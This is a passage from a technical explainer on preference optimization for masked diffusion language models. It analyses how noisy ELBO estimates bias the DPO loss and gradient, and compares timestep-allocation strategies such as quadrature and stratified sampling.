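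Up to this point Diffusion-DPO and LLaDA 1.5 use the same score. For text, a path is a series of partly masked versions of a response. The ELBO is the average of $\log \pi(\text{path}) - \log q(\text{path})$ over paths drawn from the masking process, where $q$ is the probability of the path under that process. Since $q$ is the same for the policy and the reference, it drops out of their difference:

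$$B_\theta(y) - B_{\text{ref}}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{path} \sim q} \left[ \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{path})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{path})} \right]$$

Diffusion-DPO computes this quantity for each image. The approximation it makes is another form of the gap, because the gap measures how much the random paths of the masking process differ from the paths by which the model would have reached the response.

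The methods part ways at the next step. Let $m$ be the score computed from a single random timestep, scaled so that its average over timesteps and noise is $s$. The function $-\log \sigma$ is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, so Jensen's inequality gives

$$-\log \sigma\big( \mathbb{E}[m] \big) \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}\big[ -\log \sigma(m) \big]$$

LLaDA 1.5 targets the left side, where the average is inside the log-sigmoid. Diffusion-DPO moves the average outside and minimizes the right side, which is an upper bound on the left. One random timestep per pair is then enough for an unbiased estimate of the bound, as *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) notes.

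Suppose there are only two timesteps, where $m$ is 4 and −2. The average score is 1, so the loss on the left is $-\log \sigma(1) = 0.31$. The bound on the right is the mean of 0.02 and 2.13, or 1.07. Drawing one timestep at random gives 0.02 or 2.13, which also averages 1.07. This estimate is therefore unbiased for Diffusion-DPO's loss but on average far too high for LLaDA 1.5's. The bias depends on the score variance, and averaging more timesteps inside the log-sigmoid reduces it.

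The choice also affects what the policy learns. LLaDA 1.5 gives the whole pair a weight of $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$. Diffusion-DPO gives the first timestep a weight of 0.02 and the second a weight of 0.88, so it focuses on noise levels where the policy still favors the wrong response. LLaDA 1.5's loss is closer to DPO, which requires only that the total score be high. The two losses are equal only if $m$ never varies.

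With one masked copy per ELBO, the two methods perform almost the same computation, but Diffusion-DPO uses the same timestep for the chosen and the rejected image. It also evaluates the policy and the reference on the same noisy image, as the derivation in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) shows. LLaDA 1.5 does the equivalent for text by sharing masks between the policy and the reference, whereas naive DPO draws separate masks for each.

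Work on image models also suggests that the rejected response needs careful handling. *Diffusion-SDPO* reports that pushing too hard against the rejected image can make the model worse at the preferred one, even as the difference between them grows. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026) trained a small model on points from eight clusters, half of them labeled good and half bad. Even in this simple setting, Diffusion-DPO missed the ideal distribution, and long training made the model overfit and lose variety. Neither result is about text, but the ELBO-based loss has the same structure and could fail in the same way.

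### D2-DPO for discrete data

In *Preference-Based Alignment of Discrete Diffusion Models*, Borso, Paglieri and colleagues (2025) adapted Diffusion-DPO to discrete data, such as text or protein sequences. They describe their method, D2-DPO, as the first version of DPO for discrete diffusion models.

Their derivation treats generation as a continuous-time Markov chain, which can jump from one state to another at any moment, at a rate that depends on its current state. They divide time into small steps, apply the Diffusion-DPO argument, and let the steps shrink to zero. The resulting loss compares the policy's jump rates with those of the reference and, as in Diffusion-DPO, takes the average over timesteps outside the log-sigmoid.

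For masked diffusion the loss becomes much simpler. The only possible jump is from a mask to a token, and its rate is the mask predictor's probability for that token divided by $t$. The total rate of leaving a mask is the same for the policy and the reference because each model's token probabilities sum to 1, so the terms for the total rates cancel. In the notation used here, the loss for a pair is

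$$\ell_{\text{D2}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\,\text{masks}} \log \sigma \left( \frac{\beta}{t} \left[ \sum_{i \text{ masked in } y_w} \log \frac{p_\theta(y_{w,i})}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,i})} \;-\; \sum_{i \text{ masked in } y_l} \log \frac{p_\theta(y_{l,i})}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,i})} \right] \right)$$

where each probability is conditional on the visible tokens. The expression inside the log-sigmoid is the preference score estimated from one masked copy of each response with Form A, using the same masks for policy and reference. Borso and colleagues also cover samplers that sometimes re-mask a finished token. This only multiplies the score by a factor that depends on the timestep.

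They tested D2-DPO on short bit strings. A string of length $N$ represents the integer $i$ if its first $i$ bits are 1 and the rest are 0, so most strings represent no integer. After pretraining a masked diffusion model to generate valid strings, they fine-tuned it on pairs in which an odd number was preferred to an even one. The share of odd numbers among its outputs rose above 90%. The share of valid strings dipped at first, then recovered and ended above the reference model's level.

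The test shows that the loss can shift a model's preferences without destroying the structure it has learned. It provides little evidence on whether to average inside or outside the log-sigmoid, because Borso and colleagues compared the tuned model only with the reference model. They left language modeling to future work.

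## What noisy estimates do to the loss

In training, each of the four ELBOs in the preference score is estimated from a few random maskings. The estimated score $\hat{s}$ equals the true score $s$ on average, because it is a weighted sum of unbiased estimates. But putting a noisy score through the log-sigmoid makes the loss too high on average and gives pairs the wrong weight in the gradient. Both errors depend on the score variance $V$, which is the variance of a fixed pair's estimated score across random maskings.

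### Why an unbiased score gives a biased loss

Suppose the true score of a pair is 0, and the estimate is +2 or −2 with equal chance, so it is right on average. The loss is 0.127 when the estimate is +2 and 2.127 when it is −2. The mean loss is therefore 1.127, compared with log 2, or 0.693, at the true score.

Let $f(z) = -\log \sigma(z)$ be the loss at score $z$. Overestimates and underestimates of the score do not cancel in the loss because $f$ is convex. When the true score $s$ is zero, an overestimate can lower the loss by at most 0.693, since the loss never falls below zero, but an underestimate can raise it without limit. More generally, if the estimate $\hat{s}$ is unbiased, the average of $f(\hat{s})$ is never below $f(s)$, so noise makes the estimated loss too high on average. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which also separates Diffusion-DPO's loss from LLaDA 1.5's.

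A larger batch does not remove this bias. The 2025 preprint of *LLaDA 1.5* splits the error of a batch's loss into three parts: variance from the choice of preference pairs, variance from the random masks, and bias from the masks. With $m$ pairs in a batch, both variances shrink in proportion to $1/m$, but the bias stays the same. In a batch of 64 pairs like the one above, the mean loss would have a standard deviation of only 0.125 but would still vary around 1.127.

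*On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of this. When an outer average depends nonlinearly on an inner estimate, it generally converges to the right value only if the number of samples grows at both levels. Here the outer samples are preference pairs and the inner samples are masked copies. In the example, averaging two independent score estimates before computing the loss lowers the mean loss from 1.127 to 0.910, while computing a loss from each estimate and averaging the losses leaves it at 1.127.

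### Two bounds from the slope of the loss

The main theoretical result in *LLaDA 1.5*, its Theorem 1, limits the damage in terms of $V$. Since the slope of $f$ is never steeper than 1, the first bound follows directly:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|f(\hat{s}) - f(s)\big| \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}\,|\hat{s} - s| \;\leq\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,(\hat{s} - s)^2} \;=\; \sqrt{V}$$

The second step holds because an average distance never exceeds the square root of the average squared distance. The last step holds because the score estimate is unbiased.

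The second bound says that the variance of the loss is at most $4V$. To prove it, Theorem 1 splits the distance between the loss and its own mean into two parts:

$$f(\hat{s}) - \mathbb{E}\big[f(\hat{s})\big] = \big(f(\hat{s}) - f(s)\big) + \big(f(s) - \mathbb{E}\big[f(\hat{s})\big]\big)$$

The square of a sum $a + b$ is at most $2a^2 + 2b^2$. Since $a$ and $b$ each have a mean square of at most $V$, the mean square of their sum is at most $2V + 2V = 4V$.

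The factor of 4 is unnecessary. The mean squared distance of a random number from any fixed value is smallest when that value is its mean, so

$$\text{Var}\big[f(\hat{s})\big] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}\,\big(f(\hat{s}) - f(s)\big)^2 \;\leq\; V$$

*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* gives a corresponding bound for a different preference loss, without such a factor. In the example, the score variance is 4 and the loss variance is 1, while Theorem 1 allows a loss variance of up to 16.

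*LLaDA 1.5* calls the first bound a bound on bias, but the bound limits the average absolute error. Bias is the average signed error, in which errors in opposite directions offset each other. In the example, the loss is 0.566 too low or 1.434 too high, so the average absolute error is 1.0 and the bias is 0.434.

The distinction matters most when the noise is small. An appendix to *LLaDA 1.5* shows that the first bound has the right order, because the absolute error scales with $\sqrt{V}$ if the noise has no extremely heavy tails. The argument treats $f$ as a straight line near the true score. On a straight line, errors in the two directions cancel, so all of the bias comes from the curvature of $f$.

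### A sharper bound on the bias

The second derivative of $f$ is $\sigma(z)\,\sigma(-z)$, which is largest at $z = 0$, where it equals 1/4. Taylor's theorem gives, for some $\xi$ between $s$ and $\hat{s}$,

$$f(\hat{s}) = f(s) + f'(s)\,(\hat{s} - s) + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(\xi)\,(\hat{s} - s)^2$$

On taking averages, the middle term vanishes because the score is unbiased. The last term is never negative, and its average is at most $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{4} \cdot V$. Therefore

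$$0 \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}\big[f(\hat{s})\big] - f(s) \;\leq\; \frac{V}{8}$$

Rainforth and colleagues give both kinds of bound in general form, one based on the slope of the outer function and a tighter one based on its curvature. Substituting a curvature of 1/4 into the curvature bound gives the same $V/8$.

The table extends the example by averaging several independent estimates of +2 or −2 before computing the loss.

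| Estimates averaged | Score variance $V$ | Mean loss | Bias | Curvature bound $V/8$ | Slope bound $\sqrt{V}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.127 | 0.434 | 0.500 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.910 | 0.217 | 0.250 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.807 | 0.114 | 0.125 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.752 | 0.059 | 0.063 | 0.71 |

Doubling the number of estimates halves the bias, whereas the slope bound suggests that halving it would take four times as many. The bias is also at most half the average absolute error in the score, and therefore at most $\sqrt{V}/2$, which is tighter than the curvature bound when $V$ exceeds 16.

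The bias also changes what training optimizes. The masks are drawn without regard to the model's parameters, so the average noisy gradient is exactly the gradient of the average noisy loss. For small noise, that loss is approximately

$$f(s) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(s)\,\sigma(-s)\,V$$

The policy can lower the loss by raising the preference score, as DPO intends, or by making its predictions vary less between maskings, which is unrelated to the preferences being learned.

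### The gradient

The gradient of the estimated loss is $-\sigma(-\hat{s})\,\nabla \hat{s}$. Masking noise enters it twice, through the weight $\sigma(-\hat{s})$ and through the direction $\nabla \hat{s}$. Adding and subtracting a term separates the two:

$$\sigma(-\hat{s})\,\nabla\hat{s} - \sigma(-s)\,\nabla s = \big[\sigma(-\hat{s}) - \sigma(-s)\big]\nabla\hat{s} \;+\; \sigma(-s)\,\big[\nabla\hat{s} - \nabla s\big]$$

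*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* calls these weight noise and score-gradient noise.

To limit the first term, *LLaDA 1.5* assumes that the gradient of the result from a single masked copy never has a length above some constant $C$, for any parameters, response or timestep. The length of $\nabla\hat{s}$ is then at most $D = 2\beta C$. The weight changes by at most a quarter of the error in the score and is always below 1. With $W$ for the variance of $\nabla\hat{s}$, summed over all parameters, this gives

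$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla f(\hat{s}) - \nabla f(s)\big\| \;\leq\; \frac{D}{4}\sqrt{V} + \sqrt{W}$$

*LLaDA 1.5* also states that the variance of the gradient is at most $D^2 V/8 + W$. The proof leaves out a cross term between the two kinds of noise. Allowing for it gives a slightly weaker bound, $D^2 V/8 + 2W$, which has the same implications.

*LLaDA 1.5* calls the assumption mild. The assumption can fail for Form A of the ELBO, which divides by $t$, because a single masked token at a tiny $t$ can produce an arbitrarily large gradient. Form B, which LLaDA 1.5 uses in practice, multiplies by at most $L$, so its gradient is bounded if each token's gradient is. Nobody knows the value of $C$ for a real model, so the bounds show which quantities affect the error but don't predict its size.

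The first gradient bound, like Theorem 1, concerns the average size of the error. The bias is smaller because the score-gradient noise averages to zero, so only the weight noise contributes to it. A larger batch therefore averages out the score-gradient noise, but the bias from the weights remains until $V$ falls. Mask sharing lowers $V$ but leaves $W$ unchanged, since the reference model contributes no gradient.

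### Pairs that are never finished

In exact DPO, a pair the policy has already learned has little further influence, since its weight is only 0.047 at a true score of 3. If noise adds +6 or −6 to that score with equal chance, the estimated score is 9 or −3, and the weight is 0.0001 or 0.953. The average weight is then 0.476, so the pair affects the policy about ten times as strongly as it would with the exact score.

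Noise has the opposite effect on pairs that the policy gets wrong, lowering their average weight. At a true score of −3, the weight should be 0.953, but the same noise reduces the average to 0.524.

| True score | Weight without noise | Average weight with noise of ±6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.476 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.524 |

As the noise grows, all the weights approach 0.5 on average, so training gives learned and unlearned pairs nearly equal weight. This is a concern because Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO without its weighting could make a model degenerate. Nearly equal weighting also weakens the implicit limit on how far the policy moves from the reference, because a pair whose weight stays high continues to change the policy.

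Suppose the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 47, about the level that *LLaDA 1.5* measured with separate masks. A pair's true score would then have to reach about 77 for its average weight to fall to 0.05. With $\beta = 0.2$, that score requires the policy's ELBO gain over the reference to be about 387 higher on the chosen response than on the rejected one. Without noise, a difference of 15 is enough.

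In any single update, however, the weights are far from 0.5. With this much noise, almost every estimated score is a large positive or negative number, so each pair gets a weight near 0 or 1, almost at random. In a batch of 64, roughly half the pairs contribute almost nothing.

Whether a pair gets a high weight depends partly on its masks. A heavily masked copy usually gives a low ELBO estimate, so if the policy's copy of the chosen response is heavily masked, the estimated score is low and the weight is high. A lightly masked copy of the rejected response also raises the weight. Naive DPO, with its single copies and separate masks, should therefore learn the chosen response mainly from heavily masked copies and move away from the rejected one mainly on lightly masked copies.

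The bounded weight does keep the gradient from growing in line with the noise. With four masked copies per estimate, *LLaDA 1.5* reports a score variance of 2.2 with shared masks and 2,183.7 with separate masks, while the gradient variance rose only from 2.5 to 10.6. These figures come from eight repeated calculations on each of 128 pairs, and the gradient is that of one layer in the first block, because storing the full gradient was impractical. Very noisy scores therefore need not make training diverge, and a run can look stable even when these bounded weights carry almost no information.

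### A simulation and the training curves

*LLaDA 1.5* illustrates the theory with a simulation. For each of ten variances from 0.1 to 1.0, it draws 1,000 scores from a normal distribution with mean 0, applies $\log\sigma$ to each, and compares the average with $\log\sigma(0)$. Both the bias and the variance of the result rise steadily with the variance of the score.

The sizes of both effects match the curvature argument. At a score variance of 1.0, the exact bias is about 0.11, just under the limit of 0.125. The variance of the loss is about a quarter of the score variance, because the slope of $f$ at 0 is −1/2. The simulation confirms the direction of both effects, but only for mild noise around a score of 0. LLaDA 1.5's default setting, with eight copies and shared masks, has a measured score variance of 1.0, which is at the edge of the simulated range, and the variance with separate masks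 is far outside it.

*LLaDA 1.5* plots the smoothed training loss over roughly the first 500 steps for seven configurations. The loss stays between about 0.4 and 1.0 for the five that use mask sharing. The losses for the other two, one of which is naive DPO, are so much larger that they are plotted separately, on a scale from 10 to 70.

Losses in the tens are what the theory predicts. When the noise is large, $f(z)$ is close to 0 for positive scores and close to $-z$ for negative ones. For normal noise around a true score of 0, the mean loss is then approximately

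$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\hat{s})\big] \approx \frac{\sqrt{V}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

With four copies and separate masks, $V$ is 2,183.7, the standard deviation is about 47, and the expected loss is 18.6, even though the true loss is 0.693. *LLaDA 1.5* does not report the score variance for naive DPO. Naive DPO uses one copy instead of four, so its variance should be about four times as large and its expected loss about 37.

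A standard deviation of 47 is plausible for long responses. In the earlier hypothetical example, a 100-token response had an ELBO of about −40, and a one-copy estimate of it had a standard deviation of about 17. That standard deviation grows in proportion to length. With four copies per estimate, four independent estimates per score and $\beta = 0.2$, the score's standard deviation would reach about 47 if the two responses were about 1,350 tokens each.

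The calculation is less accurate elsewhere. For one copy with shared masks, the measured score variance is 44.0, which implies a loss of about 2.7, but the plotted curve lies between 0.4 and 1.0. One likely reason is that the measured variance is an average over pairs, so a few very noisy pairs can dominate it. Those pairs add little to the loss if their true scores are high. Shared masks also produce no score noise at the start of training, when the policy and the reference are identical.

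If the noise is normal with $V$ = 2,183.7, the loss of a single pair should have a variance of about 744, but *LLaDA 1.5* reports 62.0. Batching may explain most of the difference, because averaging the loss over the paper's batches of 16 pairs would reduce 744 to about 47.

*LLaDA 1.5* also reports that the loss falls faster and ends lower with variance reduction, and takes this as a sign of better optimization. The curves are smoother because the estimates are less noisy. The lower final loss is weaker evidence of better optimization, because reducing the noise lowers the reported loss even if the model stays the same. A fair comparison would score checkpoints from every run with the same large number of masked copies.

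Reinforcement learning provides better evidence that noise harms learning. In *See Every Block Once*, He, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2026) trained LLaDA 8B Instruct with two estimators of the same objective. Each response had four blocks of tokens. One estimator evaluated four randomly chosen blocks, often repeating some and missing others, while the other evaluated every block once. Both are unbiased, but the second has lower variance. The model trained with the second estimator averaged 62.9 over five benchmarks, compared with 50.1 for random blocks, and the largest gain was on Sudoku, from 61.2 to 91.4. *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) likewise attributes unstable training to the high variance of ELBO estimates.

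The size of these results doesn't carry over to DPO, because the probability ratios in many reinforcement learning methods involve an exponential, whose curvature has no upper limit. Normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 in the log of such a ratio multiplies the average ratio by $e^2$, or 7.4. In DPO, the same noise in the score adds less than 0.5 to the loss. The lack of a log-sigmoid in these methods simplifies the analysis only for terms that use the difference directly, such as a KL penalty, although *LLaDA 1.5* suggests that it does so more generally.

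### Signs of noise in a training run

Several signs of noisy estimates can be visible during training. They follow from the calculations above and apply only to the preference loss, so any added fine-tuning loss needs to be logged separately.

- **The loss starts above 0.693.** Before the first update the policy equals the reference and every true score is 0, so any excess in the average loss is bias. When the loss is in the tens, multiplying it by 2.5 gives the approximate standard deviation of the score.
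- **More masked copies lower the loss of an unchanged model.** Using more pairs makes the average steadier without lowering it.
- **The same pair gets very different scores.** Scoring it several times with fresh masks and no update in between may even change the sign.
- **Scores are large, but about half have the wrong sign.** With a true score of 3 and a standard deviation of 47, the estimate is positive only about 53% of the time.
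- **The average weight stays near 0.5.** In a healthy run it falls as the policy learns the pairs. Here individual weights cluster near 0 and 1, and the policy keeps moving away from the reference on pairs it has already learned.

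## Spending the sampling budget: how many samples, and at which timesteps

Averaging more masked copies per ELBO estimate lowers the score variance but takes more computation. With a fixed budget of $n$ copies, the variance also depends on how the masking levels are chosen. For example, eight copies can have eight different levels, or they can share one level and differ only in which tokens are masked. Using different levels never gives a higher variance than sharing one, and in the measurements below it gives less than a third of the variance. Choosing the levels carefully, instead of drawing each one independently, could lower the variance further, although the evidence for this comes from supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning rather than DPO.

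### Two sources of variance

Let $\ell$ again be the result from one masked copy of a response. Write $g(t)$ for its average over all possible masks at timestep $t$, and $v(t)$ for its variance over those masks. (With Form B, $t$ stands for the masked share $l/L$.) The law of total variance splits the variance of any grouped quantity into the variance between the group averages and the average variance within the groups. Test scores, for example, vary because some schools have higher averages than others and because pupils differ within each school. Here each timestep is a group:

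$$\text{Var}[\ell] = \underbrace{\text{Var}_t\big[g(t)\big]}_{V_t} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_t\big[v(t)\big]}_{V_y}$$

$V_t$ comes from the choice of masking level and $V_y$ from the choice of tokens to mask at that level.

Now suppose the estimator draws one timestep and averages over $n_y$ sets of masks. The average has variance $v(t)/n_y$ at that timestep, so the total is $V_t + V_y/n_y$. Extra masks leave $V_t$ as it was, because all the copies share one timestep. Averaging over $n_t$ independent timesteps then divides everything by $n_t$:

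$$\text{Var}\big[\hat{B}\big] = \frac{V_t}{n_t} + \frac{V_y}{n_t \, n_y}$$

For a fixed budget $n = n_t \times n_y$, the second term is $V_y/n$ however the copies are divided, while the first term is smallest when $n_t = n$. *LLaDA 1.5* states this result as Proposition 1, which means drawing a new timestep for every copy and using one set of masks at each timestep. This requires no extra computation, since every copy needs its own forward pass either way. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* also spreads its budget across timesteps.

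For the response "she sells" and the probabilities used earlier, Form B returns −3.00 when both tokens are masked. It returns −1.83 when only "sells" is masked and −0.21 when only "she" is masked, which average to −1.02. This gives $V_t = 0.97$ and $V_y = 0.33$, so a single copy has a variance of 1.30.

| Four copies divided as | Variance of the ELBO estimate |
|---|---|
| 4 timesteps, 1 set of masks each | 0.33 |
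| 2 timesteps, 2 sets of masks each | 0.57 |
| 1 timestep, 4 sets of masks | 1.06 |

Four copies at the same timestep are only slightly better than one copy.

### Testing the formula on measured variances

The preference score is a weighted sum of ELBO estimates, so its variance follows the same formula with its own values of $V_t$ and $V_y$. *LLaDA 1.5* measured the score variance for five ways of allocating the sampling budget, with the policy and reference sharing the same masks in each case. Two of these measurements are enough to fit the formula, leaving three to test it.

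| Timesteps / masks per timestep | Score variance, measured | Score variance, formula | Gradient variance, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 44.0 | 8.8 | 13.0 |
| 1 / 4 | 7.3 | 7.3 (fitted) | 4.7 |
| 2 / 2 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| 4 / 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 (fitted) | 2.5 |
| 8 / 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

With four timesteps and one mask each, the formula gives $(V_t + V_y)/4 = 2.2$. With one timestep and four masks, it gives $V_t + V_y/4 = 7.3$. Solving these gives $V_t \approx 6.8$ and $V_y \approx 2.0$, so the choice of masking level accounts for about three quarters of the variance in a one-copy score.

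The three measurements with four copies rank as Proposition 1 predicts, and the formula comes close for eight copies, but it fails badly for a single copy. According to the formula, the one-copy variance should be exactly four times the variance for 4/1, and at most 29.2, which is four times the variance for 1/4. The measured value of 44.0 is above both, so no values of $V_t$ and $V_y$ can fit all the rows.

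One possible reason is that the noise has heavy tails. A few extreme maskings can then dominate a measured variance, and one set of measurements may include them while another misses them. Another possible reason is that each preference pair had only eight repeated calculations. If the noise were normal and all 128 pairs were equally noisy, the average variance would still be accurate to about 5%, so the small number of repetitions matters mainly if the tails are heavy or a few pairs are much noisier than the rest.

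The policies may also have differed. *LLaDA 1.5* used a checkpoint from VRPO training but doesn't identify it or specify whether all rows used the same one. With shared masks, the score noise is zero when the policy equals the reference and grows as they move apart. A policy a little more than twice as far from the reference would have about five times the score variance, roughly the size of the discrepancy. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

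### Where the gradient noise comes from

The variance formula also applies to the gradient of an ELBO estimate. Fitting it to the same two rows of the gradient column gives $V_t \approx 2.9$ and $V_y \approx 7.1$. The predictions are 10.0 for one copy (measured 13.0), 3.2 for 2/2 (measured 2.5) and 1.3 for 8/1 (measured 1.6). The fit is rough, partly because the measurements are of the loss gradient, which includes the noisy weight $\sigma(-\hat{s})$, but the gradient shows no discrepancy like the one in the score.

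According to this fit, about 70% of the gradient noise comes from which tokens are masked and 30% from how many. For the score, the proportions are nearly reversed. Better timesteps should therefore reduce the noise in the pair's weight, which depends on the score, more than the noise in the direction of the update.

### How many copies are enough

The score variance falls in proportion to $1/n$ while the compute grows in proportion to $n$, so each doubling of the budget removes less variance than the one before. One way to choose a stopping point is to check the pair weights from the previous section. A pair with a true score of 3 should have a weight of 0.05. If the noise is normal with the measured variances, the average weight is about 0.33 with one copy, 0.10 with four and 0.07 with eight. Sixteen copies should halve the variance again but would lower the average weight only to about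 0.06.

At this level of noise, most of the benefit comes from the first four copies, but other training runs may need more. In the earlier hypothetical example, the standard deviation of an ELBO estimate grew in proportion to the length of the response, so a response twice as long would need four times as many copies for the same variance.

The same computation could also be used to train on more preference pairs. Doubling the number of pairs takes about as much computation as doubling $n$. Like a larger batch, it averages out the score-gradient noise and the differences between pairs but doesn't correct the weights. It makes sense to raise $n$ until the weights are roughly right and to use any remaining computation for more pairs. Bie and colleagues favored more data much more strongly in LLaDA2.0, using one masked copy per ELBO estimate and 1.5 million preference pairs.

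### Noise at a fixed timestep

*LLaDA 1.5* also measured the variances with the timestep held at a single value, the same for the chosen and the rejected response.

| Timestep | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score variance | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 1.26 |
| Gradient variance | 16.4 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 7.8 |

The two rows show that the score is noisiest when most tokens are masked, while the gradient is noisiest when few are. The gradient is noisy there because few tokens contribute to it, and Form B multiplies the sum of their contributions by a large factor, $L/l$.

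*LLaDA 1.5* doesn't say how many masked copies were used for each of these values, but the gradient row suggests it was one. The row's average is 10.6, somewhat below the 13.0 measured for one copy at a random timestep, as expected when the timestep is fixed. If each value came from four copies, a single copy would have a gradient variance of about 42, far above 13.0. If each value did come from one copy, the average of the score row, 0.81, is a direct estimate of $V_y$. It is lower than the fitted 2.0, but both values imply that the choice of masks contributes the smaller part of the score noise.

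*LLaDA 1.5* points out that the score variance only about doubles from the least noisy timestep to the noisiest, whereas VRPO reduces it by orders of magnitude. The paper concludes that the main gains come from the size of the sampling budget, how it is allocated, and mask sharing, not from selecting particular timesteps.

That comparison holds $t$ fixed, which removes $V_t$, the larger source of noise, so the table shows how $v(t)$ changes with the timestep but not how $g(t)$ does. The low values suggest room for improvement, since the score variance is at most 1.3 at any one of these timesteps but 44.0 for one copy at a random timestep, or 8.8 according to the formula. A single fixed timestep would not work, because it would estimate $g(t)$ at that point instead of the ELBO, which is the average of $g$ over all timesteps. The timesteps have to cover the whole range, and independent random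 draws do this poorly. Three draws out of eight may fall close together and leave a large gap elsewhere. Proposition 1 shows how to divide a budget when the draws are independent, but not whether they should be. *LLaDA 1.5* names adaptive timestep scheduling as a promising direction that it did not study.

### Fixed timesteps and quadrature

GDPO, the reinforcement learning method in *Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization*, does not choose timesteps at random. It builds on the finding, mentioned earlier, that the masking level accounts for most of the ELBO's variance. That finding came from measurements on 1,000 web texts using Form A, where the number of masked tokens varies even at a given $t$, which adds to the mask noise. With Form B, the timestep should account for an even larger share of the variance.

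Plotted against $t$, the average loss $-g(t)$ had a similar shape for many texts: it rose steadily, and faster at higher masking levels. The ELBO is the area under the curve $g(t)$ between 0 and 1, and a few well-chosen points are enough to calculate the area under a simple curve. This is called numerical quadrature:

$$B \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, \ell\big(y^{(i)}, t_i\big)$$

GDPO uses Gaussian quadrature to fix the timesteps $t_i$ and weights $w_i$ in advance, so only the masks are random, with one set drawn per timestep. The standard two-point rule on $[0, 1]$ uses $t = 0.211$ and $t = 0.789$ with equal weights. The three-point rule uses 0.113, 0.5 and 0.887, with weights of 5/18, 4/9 and 5/18.

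Suppose a response has $g(t) = -10 - 90t^2$, so its ELBO is −40. If the masks added no noise, an estimate from one random timestep would have a standard deviation of 27. At the two timesteps used by the two-point rule, the curve has values of −14 and −66, whose mean is exactly −40. The two-point rule is exact for any polynomial up to degree three, and the three-point rule is exact up to degree five.

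Real curves are more complicated, so quadrature is generally biased. Under Form A, $g(t)$ is a polynomial because a particular set of $l$ masked positions has probability $t^l(1-t)^{L-l}$, but its degree can be as high as $L-1$. Averaging over many masks at each point does not remove the error from using only a few points, though this error should be small when the curve is smooth and simple. A theoretical analysis of GDPO shows that the loss rises with $t$ if hiding a token removes more information when more of the others are already hidden. This condition is plausible for text but hard to verify.

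In a test on another 1,000 web texts, with 16 repetitions for each, the quadrature estimates varied less than ordinary random estimates and were closer to a reference value from 1,024 random copies. Two or three quadrature points gave most of the improvement.

The gains carried over to reinforcement learning. The GDPO experiments compared four models that differed only in the ELBO estimator used to train them on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model trained with three quadrature points clearly outperformed one trained with ordinary random sampling, even though the latter used more copies. Increasing the number of quadrature points from two to three raised Countdown accuracy from 77.3% to 80.9% with 512-token responses and from 48.8% to 64.5% with 128-token responses, but made almost no difference on GSM8K.

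*Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* does not include a DPO experiment. The gain could be smaller in DPO, because GDPO exponentiates differences between ELBOs, which amplifies noise far more than DPO's log-sigmoid does. The extra copies would also increase compute by a larger proportion in DPO. In six hours of training, GDPO completed 3,500 iterations with three points, while an earlier method that used one evaluation completed 4,500. Tripling the evaluations reduced the number of iterations by only 22%, presumably because generating responses takes much of the time in reinforcement learning. DPO uses existing responses, so its compute grows almost in proportion to the number of copies.

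The bias would probably be a minor problem in DPO. If the policy and reference use the same points, their quadrature errors cancel exactly at the start of training, and afterwards the only remaining error comes from the change in the curve. Training the policy at only a few masking levels is a bigger concern. With Form B and three points, a 100-token response would always have 11, 50 or 89 masked tokens, and the policy could raise its score by improving its predictions at those levels alone. Form A reduces this risk because its counts vary around the chosen levels.

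### Stratified timesteps

Stratified sampling divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, called strata, and draws the same number of timesteps at random from each. For a budget of eight, that could mean one timestep between 0 and 1/8, one between 1/8 and 1/4, and so on. The estimate stays unbiased because the draws together cover the range evenly and every masking level can occur. The variance falls because differences between the strata no longer contribute to it.

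For a smooth curve, stratified sampling removes nearly all the timestep noise. In the earlier hypothetical 100-token response, averaging eight copies with independent masking levels left a standard deviation of about 6 from the levels alone. Drawing one level from each of eight strata would reduce it to about 0.8.

With eight independent timesteps, the fitted formula gives a score variance of roughly 1.1, of which 0.85 comes from the timesteps and 0.25 from the masks. If stratifying the timesteps removed all of the 0.85, eight copies would give the same score variance as about 35 independent ones. The gradient would benefit less, since the timesteps contribute only about 30% of its noise.

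The reported experiments are less informative than these calculations. Jia and colleagues tested stratified timesteps in supervised fine-tuning of LLaDA 8B Instruct, where each example gets one masked copy and the strata spread the timesteps across a batch. They recommend roughly as many strata as the square root of the batch size, which gave six for their batches of 32. With the same random seed, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 55.6% on GSM8K and from 53.0% to 61.9% on HiTab, a table question-answering dataset. But they ran stratified training only once on each dataset, and accuracy on HiTab with ordinary training ranged from 53.0% to 62.6% across three seeds.

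The measured loss variance was almost the same with and without strata. This is expected because the measure treats each example separately, and each example's timestep is still uniformly random. Stratification reduces noise only in the batch average.

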